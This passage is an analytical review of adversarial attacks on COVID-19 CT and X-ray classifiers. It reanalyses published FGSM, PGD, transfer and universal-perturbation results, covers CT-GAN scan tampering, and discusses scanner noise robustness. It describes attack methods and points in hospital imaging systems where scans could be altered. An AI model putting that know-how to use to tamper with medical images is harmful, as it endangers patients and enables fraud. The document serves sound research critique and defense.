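The FGSM result for VGG-16 is easier to believe because it can be compared with the earlier experiment, where VGG-16's accuracy fell past 44% at an ε of roughly 0.0025. Tripathi and Mishra needed 0.008, about three times as much, but different images and training could easily account for that.

### A network that withstood small changes

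Li and Liu also used COVID-CT and FGSM, and they state in their abstract that the attack cut accuracy from 80% to 0%. The network was a ResNet-50 with its pretrained layers frozen. They set aside 75 images for testing but attacked only the 40 without COVID-19.

| ε | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 31 | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 22 | 55% |
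| 0.5 | 19 | 47.5% |
| 0.6 | 14 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

Li and Liu judged the change invisible to the human eye at an ε of 0.1 but visible at 0.3. The classifier was as accurate as before at 0.1, and it classified two fewer images correctly at 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% at 0.9, three times the size they judged visible. Nearly all of the loss in accuracy therefore came from changes that a person would notice.

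The paper also describes an adversarial image at an ε of 0.1 as successful and invisible, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Perhaps "successful" means only that the software produced an image.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.9 leaves little of the original image. Pixels that the attack brightens end up between 0.9 and 1, and those it darkens end up between 0 and 0.1. The slice becomes a pattern of nearly white and nearly black pixels determined by the gradient, and a network's classification of it may have nothing to do with the lungs.

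The choice of test images makes this worse. If the network labeled every badly damaged image "COVID-19", it would score 0% on the 40 images without COVID-19, as it did, and 100% on the 35 images with it. Attacking both groups would have distinguished this behavior from a real adversarial effect, because FGSM is designed to move the prediction for each image away from its correct label.

*Research on Adversarial Attacks and Enhancing Defense Capabilities* (Li, 2024), a thesis by the paper's first author, provides part of that test. It used the same dataset and split, and a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy, 76.27%. This time FGSM was applied to all 75 test images and reduced accuracy to 5.33%, or 4 correct. A network that labeled every image COVID-19 would have scored 47%, so the attack in the thesis caused both false positives and false negatives.

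Li reports these accuracies without giving ε, but the 2023 table allows a rough estimate. If only 4 images with or without COVID-19 were still classified correctly, then at most 4 of the 40 without COVID-19 were, and reaching that level in the earlier experiment took an ε between 0.7 and 0.8. If the network and code were the same, the changes to the images in the thesis attack were far above the visible level. If ε was small, the code or the pixel scale must have changed between the two works.

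Li also tested DenseNet-121, which has more layers and denser connections between them. FGSM lowered its accuracy from 84% to 40%. MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that uses a running total of earlier gradients at each step, lowered both networks' accuracy to 0%. The missing ε limits what we can conclude from these results about small changes.

### A factor of 140

VGG16's accuracy fell to 18% at an ε of 0.005, while ResNet-50's fell to 17.5% at an ε of 0.7, which is 140 times as large. Both groups used FGSM on images from the same dataset. The difference in ε could have several causes.

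One of the two tests used images from both classes, and the other used only images without COVID-19. This could matter because a classifier can be easier to fool on one class than on the other. But VGG16 misclassified 148 of its 150 images at an ε of 0.01, so a tiny change was enough to fool it on both classes.

The choice of network doesn't seem to be enough to explain the difference either. FGSM broke Ma and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks for eye photographs and chest X-rays at an ε of 1/255. Those networks didn't classify CT images, but Tripathi and Mishra's ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same type, did, and it fell to 43.7% at an ε of 0.008. Li and Liu's ResNet-50 would have needed an ε slightly above 0.5, more than 60 times as large, to fall that far.

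Software for networks pretrained on ImageNet often normalises pixels before they reach the network, by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Li and Liu added their perturbation after this step, an ε of 0.7 would equal about 0.16 of the grey scale, and the factor of 140 would shrink to about 32. They mention preprocessing but don't specify it.

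The visibility of the noise provides an independent check on this assumption. If it holds, Li and Liu's ε of 0.3, which produced visible noise, would be 0.07 of the grey scale, the level at which noise also became visible in the VGG16 study. Their ε of 0.1, which produced no visible noise, would be 0.02, or about 6 grey levels. This agreement makes the assumed normalisation plausible but doesn't prove it.

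The same check shows that scaling cannot explain the whole factor of 140. For that, Li and Liu's 0.3 would have to be as small as 0.002 on the other paper's scale, which is half a grey level and too small for anyone to see.

The scale in the VGG16 experiment is also uncertain. Inception-v3 preprocessing usually scales pixels from −1 to 1, which would halve the true size of each ε. VGG16 preprocessing usually keeps pixels on a scale about 255 wide, where an ε of 0.09 would be about a tenth of a grey level and invisible. The researchers could see the noise at an ε of about 0.09, so they can't have added it on that scale.

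Freezing a layer stops training from changing its parameters, but the gradient can normally still pass back through it to the image. The Inception-v3 model also had frozen layers, and it was the most fragile network at the smallest changes. If Li and Liu's software had blocked the gradient completely, the attack would not have worked.

Li and Liu's published algorithm differs slightly from ordinary FGSM. It computes the gradient once, on the original image, then takes larger and larger steps along the same pattern until the classifier's answer changes. Because it also tries every smaller step, it should do at least as well as a single full-size step, which makes the weak result harder to explain.

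An error in the gradient would explain it better. For example, if the software computed the gradient for a differently processed image, the pattern would act almost like random noise. The network's dropout layer, which switches off half of its inputs at random during training, could also have disturbed the gradient if the software left it on. The curve is flat up to 0.3 and then falls steadily, which would fit a pattern that gradually obscures the image.

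These explanations remain guesses without the code. The published results allow a partial check of the scale and the frozen layers, as above, but not of the gradient. Li and Liu offer their data on request, and COVID-CT is public, so another group could train the same network and repeat the attack on a known pixel scale. It could also shuffle each FGSM pattern among the pixels, as Bortsova and colleagues did. If the shuffled patterns lowered accuracy as much as the originals, the attack was no better than noise.

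Until someone does this, the smaller values are more credible because they roughly agree with Tripathi and Mishra's FGSM result and with the results of attacks on other kinds of medical images, while no other result supports Li and Liu's curve.

### How firm are the accuracies?

A test on only 40 images has a wide margin of error. For 32 correct out of 40, the 95% interval (the range of true accuracies that fit the result) is about 65% to 90%. Even 0 correct out of 40 fits a true accuracy as high as 9%. The VGG16 test used more images, so its intervals are narrower, at about 77% to 89% before the attack and 29% to 44% at an ε of 0.003. These intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the drop in accuracy.

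These intervals are somewhat too narrow because they assume that the images are independent, and some people contributed several images to COVID-CT. The accuracies on clean images may also be too high, because neither the VGG16 researchers nor Li and Liu describe keeping each person's images on one side of the train-test split. The comparison between attacked and clean images is more reliable because it uses the same test images at every ε. When ten images change from right to wrong between ε = 0 and ε = 0.4, that change is real, whatever the network's accuracy on new patients would be.

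The VGG16 paper reports the same confusion matrix, the table that counts each kind of right and wrong answer, for both of its CT classifiers. This could be chance or a copying error. If the two networks had the same underlying error rates and made their errors independently, all four counts would match in about one test in 125. They would match more often if the networks found the same images difficult. The attack table also lists 126 correct answers for both networks before the attack, which gives some support to the clean accuracy of 84%. The sensitivity and specificity of Inception-v3 have less support.

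The paper's abstract gives an ε of 0.003 for CT, followed by accuracies of 36% for VGG16 and 40% for Inception-v3. A reader would reasonably assume that both accuracies were measured at 0.003, but the 40% was measured at 0.0007. At 0.003, Inception-v3's accuracy had fallen to 21.3%. The abstract makes the two networks look about equally fragile, but their accuracies differed by 31 percentage points at 0.0007.

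Li and Liu's clean accuracy of 76.27% can't come from a single run on 75 test images, because 57 correct answers would give 76.00% and 58 would give 77.33%. They call the figure an average, and five runs with 286 correct answers out of 375 in total would produce it, but the attack table seems to describe a single run.

### Other CT evidence

Attacks on COVID-19 CT have also targeted segmentation networks, which label each pixel instead of giving one answer for the whole image. In *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* (2021), Qi, Gong and colleagues attacked a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, that outlined the lungs in 20 CT scans of people with COVID-19. With an ε of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 256 grey levels, FGSM lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 69.2%. PGD lowered it to 69.4%, and the researchers' own attack lowered it to 60.8%.

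Their attack adds a second aim to the usual one of raising the loss. At each step, the software blurs the current perturbation, adds the blurred version to the original image and computes the network's output again. It then favours perturbations for which the blurred and unblurred versions give similar outputs. In the usual notation, with η for the perturbation and W for the blur, it maximises

J(f(x + η), y) − α · J(f(x + η), f(x + W∗η)),

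where f(x) is the network's output, J is the loss and α, which the researchers set to 1, controls the weight of the second aim. The resulting pattern varies much less than an FGSM pattern, with a variance of 0.001 against 0.087. A smoother pattern might also survive resizing better, since averaging neighbouring pixels cancels fine detail first, but the experiment did not test this.

These segmentation results can't be compared directly with the classification results. A segmentation network can get some pixels wrong and still outline most of the lung, so its accuracy falls gradually. A classifier gives one answer per image, and a small shift in its score can make that answer wrong. The experiment does show that more than one kind of COVID-19 CT network is vulnerable to attack, though the image changes were much larger than those that broke VGG16.

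Recent work has mostly moved from CT to other types of images. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) attacked classifiers for chest X-rays, brain MRI and eye photographs, and focused on detecting the attacks. They describe FGSM and PGD perturbations as typically within 1% of the pixel scale, close to the sizes that broke VGG16.

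A CT study from the same year, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), is closer to the question, though its images are not COVID-19 scans. It tests a model observer, a program that stands in for a human reader when researchers compare scan settings. The researchers trained five versions of the network on 30,000 CT images and kept related images together when they split the data, which avoids the leakage that weakens many COVID-19 results. In an example image, a one-step gradient attack with an ε of 0.01 made an invisible change that caused the network to misclassify a target it had identified correctly. This is weak evidence about any particular COVID-19 classifier, but it makes it less likely that the small values from 2020 and 2021 came only from small datasets and careless splits.

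### Does the change survive being saved?

If the original pixels were whole numbers, saving the images as 8-bit files would erase changes smaller than half a grey level, an ε of about 0.002. In the VGG16 experiment, this would erase the changes at all six tested values from 0.0001 to 0.001, including 0.0007, the value that reduced Inception-v3 to 40%.

Rounding would also change the larger ε values, turning both 0.003 and 0.005 into one grey level (an ε of 0.0039) and both 0.007 and 0.009 into two. With a one-level change, VGG16 would probably score between 18% and 36%, and Inception-v3 about 21%. Rounding would therefore rule out the results at the smallest ε values, but the attack would still break both networks.

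The outcome is different if the pixels are not whole numbers before the attack. Resizing a slice produces fractions of a grey level, and some programs keep them. Suppose an attacker adds 0.18 of a level to such an image and then saves it in whole levels. About 18% of the pixels round to a level one step away from where they would have been without the attack, so the average change is still 0.18 of a level in the direction the attacker chose. In the linear approximation, much of the effect on the classifier's score would survive, with some extra rounding noise. The researchers could have tested this by saving their adversarial images, loading them again and reclassifying them.

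DICOM files usually store whole HU values, so an ε of 0.0007, about 1 HU in the lung window, is roughly the smallest change the original file can record. Software that prepares the slice for the classifier may remove a change that small. Converting the slice to 8 bits erases it in most pixels, and converting to JPG would add compression errors several times as large.

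## Who could alter a scan, and what would they need to know?

The researchers who fooled COVID-19 CT classifiers with the smallest image changes had trained the networks themselves, so they could compute the gradients. They could also change an image just before the network received it. Someone trying to fool a classifier in a hospital would usually have less access and know less about the network.

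### Who would gain

Insurance fraud is the motive that the papers name most often. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) focuses on the United States, where many doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and describes a scenario in which an insurer pays only if an algorithm confirms the diagnosis. A dermatologist who wanted to bill for unnecessary surgery could add adversarial noise to skin photographs, choosing borderline cases in which a human reviewer would also hesitate. An insurer could add noise to mildly positive images to avoid paying for treatment. A drug company could alter the chest CTs from a trial so that an algorithm reported a better response to its drug. These cases are hypothetical, but the paper also cites a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary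 procedures.

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) lists other motives, including sabotaging research, driving a political candidate out of an election with a false cancer diagnosis, and demanding a ransom to reveal which scans are fake. In its version of insurance fraud, a policyholder adds signs of injury to their own scan.

The motive is less clear for COVID-19. Li and Liu mention insurance fraud but don't explain which payment would depend on a CT classifier's output. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020) suggests that an attacker could raise or lower the number of recorded cases, which might affect how cautiously people behave.

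### Where the image could change

A CT scan passes through several computers before a classifier receives it. The scanner's workstation sends the slices to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the hospital's store of scans, and other computers load copies from there. Someone could alter a scan on its way to the archive, in the archive, or in the software that opens it. Hospital staff could also alter scans before sending them to an insurer or a trial sponsor.

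Mirsky and colleagues tested one of these points with a hospital's permission. They connected a device to the radiology network and intercepted an unencrypted CT scan of a medical dummy. The company that supplied the PACS software told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, although someone who can read an image can't always replace it.

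Where someone alters the scan affects how small the change can be. Processing before the network can erase the smallest changes to a stored scan. A change made just before the network avoids this processing, but someone who controls the software at that point could probably change the classifier's answer directly.

### What the attacker knows

| Attack | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| White-box | The network's design and parameters, and therefore its gradients |
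| Black-box with queries | The ability to submit images and read the answers |
| Black-box by transfer | A substitute network, with no access to the real one |

Some papers add a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as those who know the network's design but not its parameters. Li and Liu also count an attacker who can read the output probabilities as grey-box, while Li's later thesis classifies attacks based on output scores as black-box.

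People with a motive for fraud rarely have white-box access. According to *SoK* (2024), a review of security risks in healthcare AI, doctors and other practitioners usually have only black-box access, and patients generally have none. Query-based attacks need repeated outputs from the classifier, and its owner might notice a long series of nearly identical scans. Li's thesis proposes a method that needs fewer queries. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-source model by downloading its parameters. COVID-Net, an open-source network for chest X-rays, also has public training images.

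### Why an attack on one network can fool another

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, computes the adversarial perturbation on it, and then uses the altered image against the target classifier. According to *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, the surrogate should do the same task as the target classifier but does not need the same design.

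The linear example with 50,176 pixels shows why an attack designed for one classifier can work on another. In that example, a change of ε = 0.003 shifted the first classifier's score by 0.15. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, and their signs match the first classifier's at 60% of the pixels. The same change then pushes the second score in the intended direction at 60% of the pixels and in the opposite direction at 40%, so the net shift is a fifth as large, or 0.03. This is still about 45 times the shift from a typical random change of the same size. To reverse a score of 0.1, the attacker would need an ε of about 0.01 instead of 0.002. If the signs matched at only half the pixels, the attack would do no better than random noise.

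Networks that start from the same pretrained parameters should agree more, because training on a small medical dataset may not change those parameters much. Finlayson and colleagues point out that nearly all the most successful medical image classifiers were built from a small set of ImageNet networks, and that researchers usually publish which one they used. COVID-19 CT classifiers fit this description well.

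Bortsova and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining made attacks on eye photographs and chest X-rays more effective when the surrogate and target had different designs, as it had when they shared a design. On eye photographs, the target's AUC fell to 0.24 when both networks were pretrained and to 0.55 when both started from random parameters. On chest X-rays, it fell to 0.50 and 0.64. On lymph node images, attacks were slightly less effective with pretraining. Pretraining had not improved performance on unaltered lymph node images, so the networks may have kept less of what they learned from photographs.

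The surrogate's training images also matter. The next table shows the target's AUC for networks that started from random parameters, averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks. The attacks used an ε of 0.02, as in the comparison with shuffled patterns.

| Surrogate | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
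| Same design, different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The "different images" used to train the surrogate came from the same source as the target model's training images, so attacks made with a surrogate trained on another hospital's scans might be even less effective. Bortsova and colleagues also found that the changes to the images became visible before transfer attacks reached their full strength, and concluded that medical classifiers may not be very easy to attack without access to the model.

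Classifiers did much worse in tests where conditions were more favourable to the attacker. Finlayson and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 networks using surrogate networks of the same design. Both the targets and the surrogates were pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 91% to 0.01% on eye photographs, from 95% to 15% on chest X-rays and from 88% to 38% on skin images. An attacker could come close to these conditions when targeting a research classifier trained on the public COVID-CT dataset. A hospital product trained on private scans would be harder to attack.

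### Transfer between COVID-19 classifiers

The most direct test of transfer for COVID-19 diagnosis used chest X-rays, not CT. In *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024) trained two pretrained networks, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, on 5,259 X-rays, about half of them from COVID-19 patients. They used ResNet50 to compute the attacks, then tested the altered images on both networks.

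| Attack | ε | ResNet50 accuracy | EfficientNet-B0 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.01 | 91.6% | 79.2% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 68.4% | 50.1% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 84.7% | 50.9% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 55.2% | 50.0% |

The results do not firmly support Akhtom and colleagues' conclusions that the attacks transfer and that ResNet50 is more robust than EfficientNet-B0. An attack should normally do the most damage to the network on which it was computed, but here it did more to the other one. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy was 50% because it labelled every image COVID-19 at an ε of 0.05 or more. Random noise of the same size might have had this effect too, but the study did not test this. It also does not report the networks' accuracy on unaltered images. The FGSM tests used as many images as the training set, which suggests that the networks had already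 seen them. The number of images in the PGD tests varied from 2,220 to 5,259.

Li's thesis has a similar problem. It tested transfer between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or normal lungs. Attacks computed on ResNet-50 lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy from 96.0% to 73.6%, and attacks in the other direction lowered ResNet-50's from 95.9% to 72.8%. But 422 of the 580 test images showed pneumonia, so a network that labelled every image "pneumonia" would also score 72.8%. The altered images may have pushed both networks towards that label.

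No published study seems to have tested whether a change designed to fool one COVID-19 CT classifier also fools another. Such transfer is likely among research models, because they share public data and pretrained networks, but how large the change would need to be is unknown.

### One pattern for every image

FGSM and PGD compute a new pattern for each image, whereas a universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. To make one, the software adds the current pattern to each image in a training set. Whenever the classifier still gives its original answer, the software adjusts the pattern to change that answer, then scales the pattern back to the permitted size.

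A single pattern can work on many images because their gradients have much in common. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every image, so a pattern that lowers one score by 0.15 lowers them all by 0.15. Deep networks are only partly linear, so the shift varies from image to image.

Hirano and colleagues tested universal patterns on two versions of COVID-Net, again with X-rays. They built the patterns from 13,569 training images and tried them on 231 others. They measured a pattern's strength as its magnitude relative to the average magnitude of an image. When they limited how much each pixel could change, a strength of 1% allowed a change of about 2.4 grey levels and 2% allowed about 4.7.

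At a strength of 1%, the patterns fooled the networks on 58% to 81% of the test images, depending on the network and how the researchers measured the patterns' size. At 2%, they fooled the networks on 86% to 87%. Random patterns fooled them on at most 4% of images at 1% strength and 22% at 2%. These figures seem to count images whose label changed, although the paper defines a fooled image as one with a wrong label. The lowest rate for random patterns, 0.4%, is far below the networks' ordinary error rates of 6% to 7%, so it can't include every wrong label.

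The rate of 86% to 87% is close to the limit imposed by the test set, which had 100 normal images, 100 with other pneumonia and 31 with COVID-19. The networks labelled almost every image COVID-19, and 200 of the 231 images (86.6%) did not show it. The attack therefore produced false positives and hardly any false negatives.

An attacker could also steer the classifier towards a chosen answer. At a strength of 2%, patterns aimed at one class moved 94% to 100% of the test images into that class. Hiding COVID-19 was harder at 1%, where the smaller network still recognised almost all the COVID-19 images. The researchers suggest this may be because only 152 of the training images showed COVID-19 and the training gave them extra weight.

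These attacks were white-box and also used the training images. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, showed that an attacker does not need the medical images. They computed patterns from 100,000 ordinary photographs, using the gradients of networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on medical images. At a strength of 4%, the patterns fooled the networks on about 80% of skin images and 50% of chest X-rays. Training the networks from random parameters reduced the effect but did not remove it. An attacker would still need the classifier's parameters, or a surrogate network similar enough for the pattern to transfer.

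Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, found the same weakness in seven network designs for diagnosing skin cancer, diabetic eye disease and pneumonia. Nobody appears to have repeated the COVID-Net test on a COVID-19 CT classifier. Nothing in the mechanism is specific to X-rays, so a CT classifier would probably be vulnerable too. But slices from different heights in the chest look very different, which might make a single pattern less effective across a whole scan.

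### Changing what the scan shows

Mirsky and colleagues changed the anatomy shown in lung CT scans, whereas an adversarial perturbation leaves the lungs looking the same to a radiologist. Their system, CT-GAN, is a generative adversarial network, which trains one network to make fake images and another to detect them. It cuts a small block out of a scan, fills in the middle to match the surrounding tissue, and puts the block back. One version adds nodules that look like cancer, and the other removes them.

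Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 lung scans without knowing that some were fake. Software had added cancer to 30 of the scans and removed it from 30 others. In the per-patient results, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added nodules and found none in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with cancer removed.

A cancer-screening network did almost as badly, getting all 30 scans with added cancer wrong and 26 of the 30 with cancer removed. The four exceptions appear in the paper's detailed results, but its text says the tampering fooled the network every time, and *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) repeats this claim.

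The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. Added cancers still fooled them 70% of the time and removed cancers 90%, according to the paper's results section, though its introduction gives 60% and 87%. Both pairs of figures are rough because there were only 20 scans, but warning the radiologists clearly did not solve the problem.

These results concern lung cancer. Convincing edits might be harder to make for COVID-19, which often leaves hazy patches across both lungs, whereas a nodule is small and compact. This kind of tampering makes large changes to a small part of the scan, so the perturbation size ε is of little use for describing it.

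### Why not do something simpler?

Someone who can alter a scan could also swap it for another patient's, edit the written report or delete the file. Criminals who break into hospital systems already use ransomware, and dishonest doctors can bill for services that patients never received, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. *SoK* cites US charges against 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over frauds that cost $1.6 billion.

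Finlayson and colleagues reply that swapping scans is easier to catch than adding an adversarial perturbation. Medical images can be as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones, or check whether someone has submitted it before. A perturbed scan would pass both checks because it still shows the right patient. Bortsova and colleagues say this kind of fraud could also be harder to detect than a false diagnosis code, since the image appears to support the claim.

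These replies are convincing when one party supplies the image and another runs the classifier. A clinic that sends scans to an insurer's software can edit the scans but not the software's output. The threat depends on whether insurers base payments on that output. Finlayson and colleagues expected in 2018 that they would, but did not show it. The argument is weaker for COVID-19, because an insurer or health authority could ask for an RT-PCR result instead.

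It is less clear why an outsider would break into a hospital to add an adversarial perturbation, since a radiologist who also reads the scan could still see the lesions. Changing the anatomy would be more useful to the attacker, though crude editing may not fool a radiologist. When Mirsky and colleagues had software paste real nodules into ten healthy scans, one radiologist identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

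No real attack on a clinical imaging classifier appears to have been publicly reported as of 2026. Finlayson and colleagues and Bortsova and colleagues base their arguments on incentives and experiments rather than real cases, and the hospital test by Mirsky and colleagues was a demonstration. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because after a successful attack the scan would look normal and the wrong result would resemble an ordinary classifier error.

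## How do scanner noise, artefacts and scan settings affect the classifiers?

A classifier's output can also change when nobody has tampered with the scan. Pixel values always differ between two scans of the same chest, because the number of X-rays that reach the detectors varies by chance and hospitals choose different scan settings. These differences are often larger than the adversarial perturbations that made COVID-19 classifiers fail, although a random change usually does less harm than an adversarial one of the same size. Few experiments have measured how these differences between scans affect COVID-19 classifiers, so much of the evidence comes from networks that perform other tasks on CT images.

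### Why a lower dose means more noise

X-rays arrive as separate photons, and the number that reaches a detector varies at random. If a detector should receive N photons on average, the actual count typically differs from N by √N, which is a relative error of 1/√N. With 10,000 photons the typical error is 100, or 1%. At a quarter of the dose it is 50 out of 2,500, or 2%. Noise in the finished image follows the same rule, so

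noise at new dose = noise at old dose × √(old dose / new dose).

Radiographers control the dose mainly through the product of tube current and exposure time, measured in milliampere-seconds (mAs). Lowering this product from 200 to 25 mAs multiplies the noise by √8, or about 2.8.

Fewer photons get through the shoulders than through the lungs, so the noise varies across the body. Reconstruction also spreads each detector's error along the whole path of the beam, and the kernel then filters the result. Neighbouring pixels therefore share some of their error, so the noise looks like grain rather than separate dots. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, scanned a phantom, a life-size model of a human body, 20 times with the same settings. When they subtracted the average image, the remaining noise was uneven and followed the anatomy.

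Very low doses can also shift the average HU value. One reason is that the computer takes the logarithm of each photon count, and random variation in the count shifts the average logarithm by about 1/(2N), where N is the average count. This shift is negligible with thousands of photons but not with ten. *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (2026) examines software that measures tissue density on chest CT. For large areas of soft tissue, a shift in HU values caused most of the loss of accuracy at ultra-low dose, and correcting the shift recovered much of the lost accuracy.

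### Kernels, thick slices, movement, metal and compression

Changing the kernel affects the texture of the whole image and can also shift the HU values. In *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification*, a study of people with chronic lung disease, the median was around −1045 HU with one family of kernels and between −998 and −990 HU with another. If the kernels alone caused this gap, they shifted the values by about as much as an ε of 8/255 allows in a lung window. The best kernel may also differ between radiologists and software. According to *Assessing the influence of kernel selection on chest computed tomography image quality*, earlier research tends to favour sharp kernels for assessing lung nodules, while computer-aided detection has worked better with smooth ones.

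Slice thickness trades noise against detail. A 5 mm slice collects four times as many photons as a 1.25 mm slice, so it has half the noise. The scanner settings in the work of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Convolution kernel and iterative reconstruction affect the diagnostic performance*, follow this rule exactly, with a target of 12 HU at 5 mm corresponding to 24 HU at 1.25 mm. But a thick slice also averages different tissues together. Suppose a layer of consolidation 2 mm deep, at 0 HU, lies in healthy lung at −850 HU. It fills 40% of a 5 mm slice, which gives

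0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−850) = −510 HU.

The same lesion can look like consolidation in thin CT slices and like ground-glass opacity in thick ones, because its measured density in thick slices is close to that of ground glass.

CT images are reconstructed on the assumption that the patient keeps still while the X-ray tube rotates, which took half a second on Zhao and colleagues' scanner. People with COVID-19 are often short of breath and may not manage to hold their breath during the scan. Breathing blurs the vessels, doubles some edges and can leave hazy areas. A patient who cannot breathe in fully also has less air in the lungs, so healthy tissue is denser and looks a little more like ground glass.

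Metal, such as a pacemaker or surgical wire, absorbs nearly all the photons along some paths. The reconstruction has almost no information from those paths and produces bright and dark streaks that can cross the lungs. JPG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards some of the fine detail in each, which can leave faint block edges.

Researchers often imitate scanner variation with Gaussian noise. They add a random number to each pixel, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. This captures only one of the effects above reasonably well.

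| Cause | Effect on the image | What independent Gaussian noise captures |
|---|---|---|
| Lower dose | Grainy, uneven noise, and an HU shift at very low doses | The amount of noise, but not its grain or the shift |
| Sharper kernel | Crisper edges and more fine-grained noise | Part of the added noise |
| Thicker slices | Less noise, with small structures blurred | Nothing |
| Breathing | Blur, double edges and haze | Nothing |
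| Metal | Long streaks | Nothing |
| JPG compression | Lost detail and block edges | Very little |

Gaussian noise added independently to each pixel lacks the grain of real scanner noise. Resizing removes less of a grainy pattern than of an independent one, so a test that adds Gaussian noise to the full-size slice will probably understate how much noise reaches the network on a real low-dose scan.

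### Fifteen corruptions on COVID-19 slices

The broadest test on COVID-19 CT is by Xiang and colleagues, who applied 15 common corruptions to slices from the Brazilian dataset. The corruptions come from a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for photographs, and include Gaussian noise, several kinds of blur, contrast changes, JPG compression and shot noise, which imitates random photon counts. Each comes in five strengths, and the researchers averaged the error rate over all five.

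All the models compared were trained on images altered by an attack (adversarial training). The best-performing alternative to the paper's own method was adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also alters the network's parameters during training. The table gives the error rates, with the first column calculated from the reported clean accuracies.

| Model | Unaltered images | Average of 15 corruptions | Shot noise |
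|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues' method | 7.0% | 22.4% | 10.4% |
| AWP | 9.5% | 25.1% | 16.9% |

On average, the new method made fewer errors than AWP on the corrupted images because it was more accurate to begin with. The corruptions raised the two error rates by almost the same amount, an average of 15.4 percentage points for the new method and 15.6 for AWP. However, the new method seems to tolerate shot noise better, which added 3.4 points to its error rate and 7.4 to AWP's.

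The average is also hard to apply to hospitals because the benchmark includes snow, frost and fog, which no scanner produces. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their method did slightly worse than AWP on some of these effects. Leaving out all three would probably widen the method's lead, but it is unclear by how much because the paper plots most of the individual error rates without listing them.

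Shot noise is the corruption closest to scanner physics, but the resemblance is limited. The benchmark replaces each pixel value x with

Poisson(λx) / λ,

where Poisson(λx) is a random count with average λx, and a smaller λ gives more noise. The noise therefore grows with the brightness of the pixel and vanishes in black areas. In a real scan, the noise at a point depends on how much tissue the beam crossed on its way through the body, so dark lung between the shoulders can be very noisy. The benchmark also adds its noise after reconstruction, so there is no grain. The 10.4% is not an estimate of the error rate on low-dose scans.

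These results are also weak evidence about the ordinary classifiers of 2020 and 2021, because all the models were trained on images in which each pixel's value could change by up to 8/255, which may have made them less sensitive to fine noise. The reported error on unaltered images may be too low, because the paper doesn't mention keeping each patient's slices in either the training set or the test set, not both.

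### Changing the display window

Xiang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the display window. They trained networks on lung-window images to grade disease severity on MosMedData's five-step scale, then tested them on mediastinal-window images of the same kind of scan. They compared their method with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, a version that balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on adversarial ones.

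| Model | Lung window | Mediastinal window | What it mostly answered in the mediastinal window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 88.1% | 13.7% | "Healthy" or "critical" |
| TRADES | 94.3% | 26.2% | "Healthy" |
| Xiang and colleagues' method | 93.3% | 61.2% | "Mild" |

The network's score of 61.2% is slightly below the 61.6% that a program would get by answering "mild" every time, since 684 of the 1,110 people in MosMedData have mild disease. The results for each grade show that the network did almost exactly this. Its specificity for "mild" was 1.4%, so it gave that label to nearly all the people without mild disease too. It never answered "moderate", "severe" or "critical". If the test included all 1,110 people, which would fit the figures, the network recognised about 4 of the 254 healthy ones.

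Xiang and colleagues write that their model can still tell positive from negative patients in the mediastinal window, and they cite its F1 score of 75.9 for the mild grade. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of "mild" answers that are right. Always answering "mild" would give a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 61.6%, and therefore an F1 of

2 × 0.616 × 1 / (0.616 + 1) = 0.763, or 76.3.

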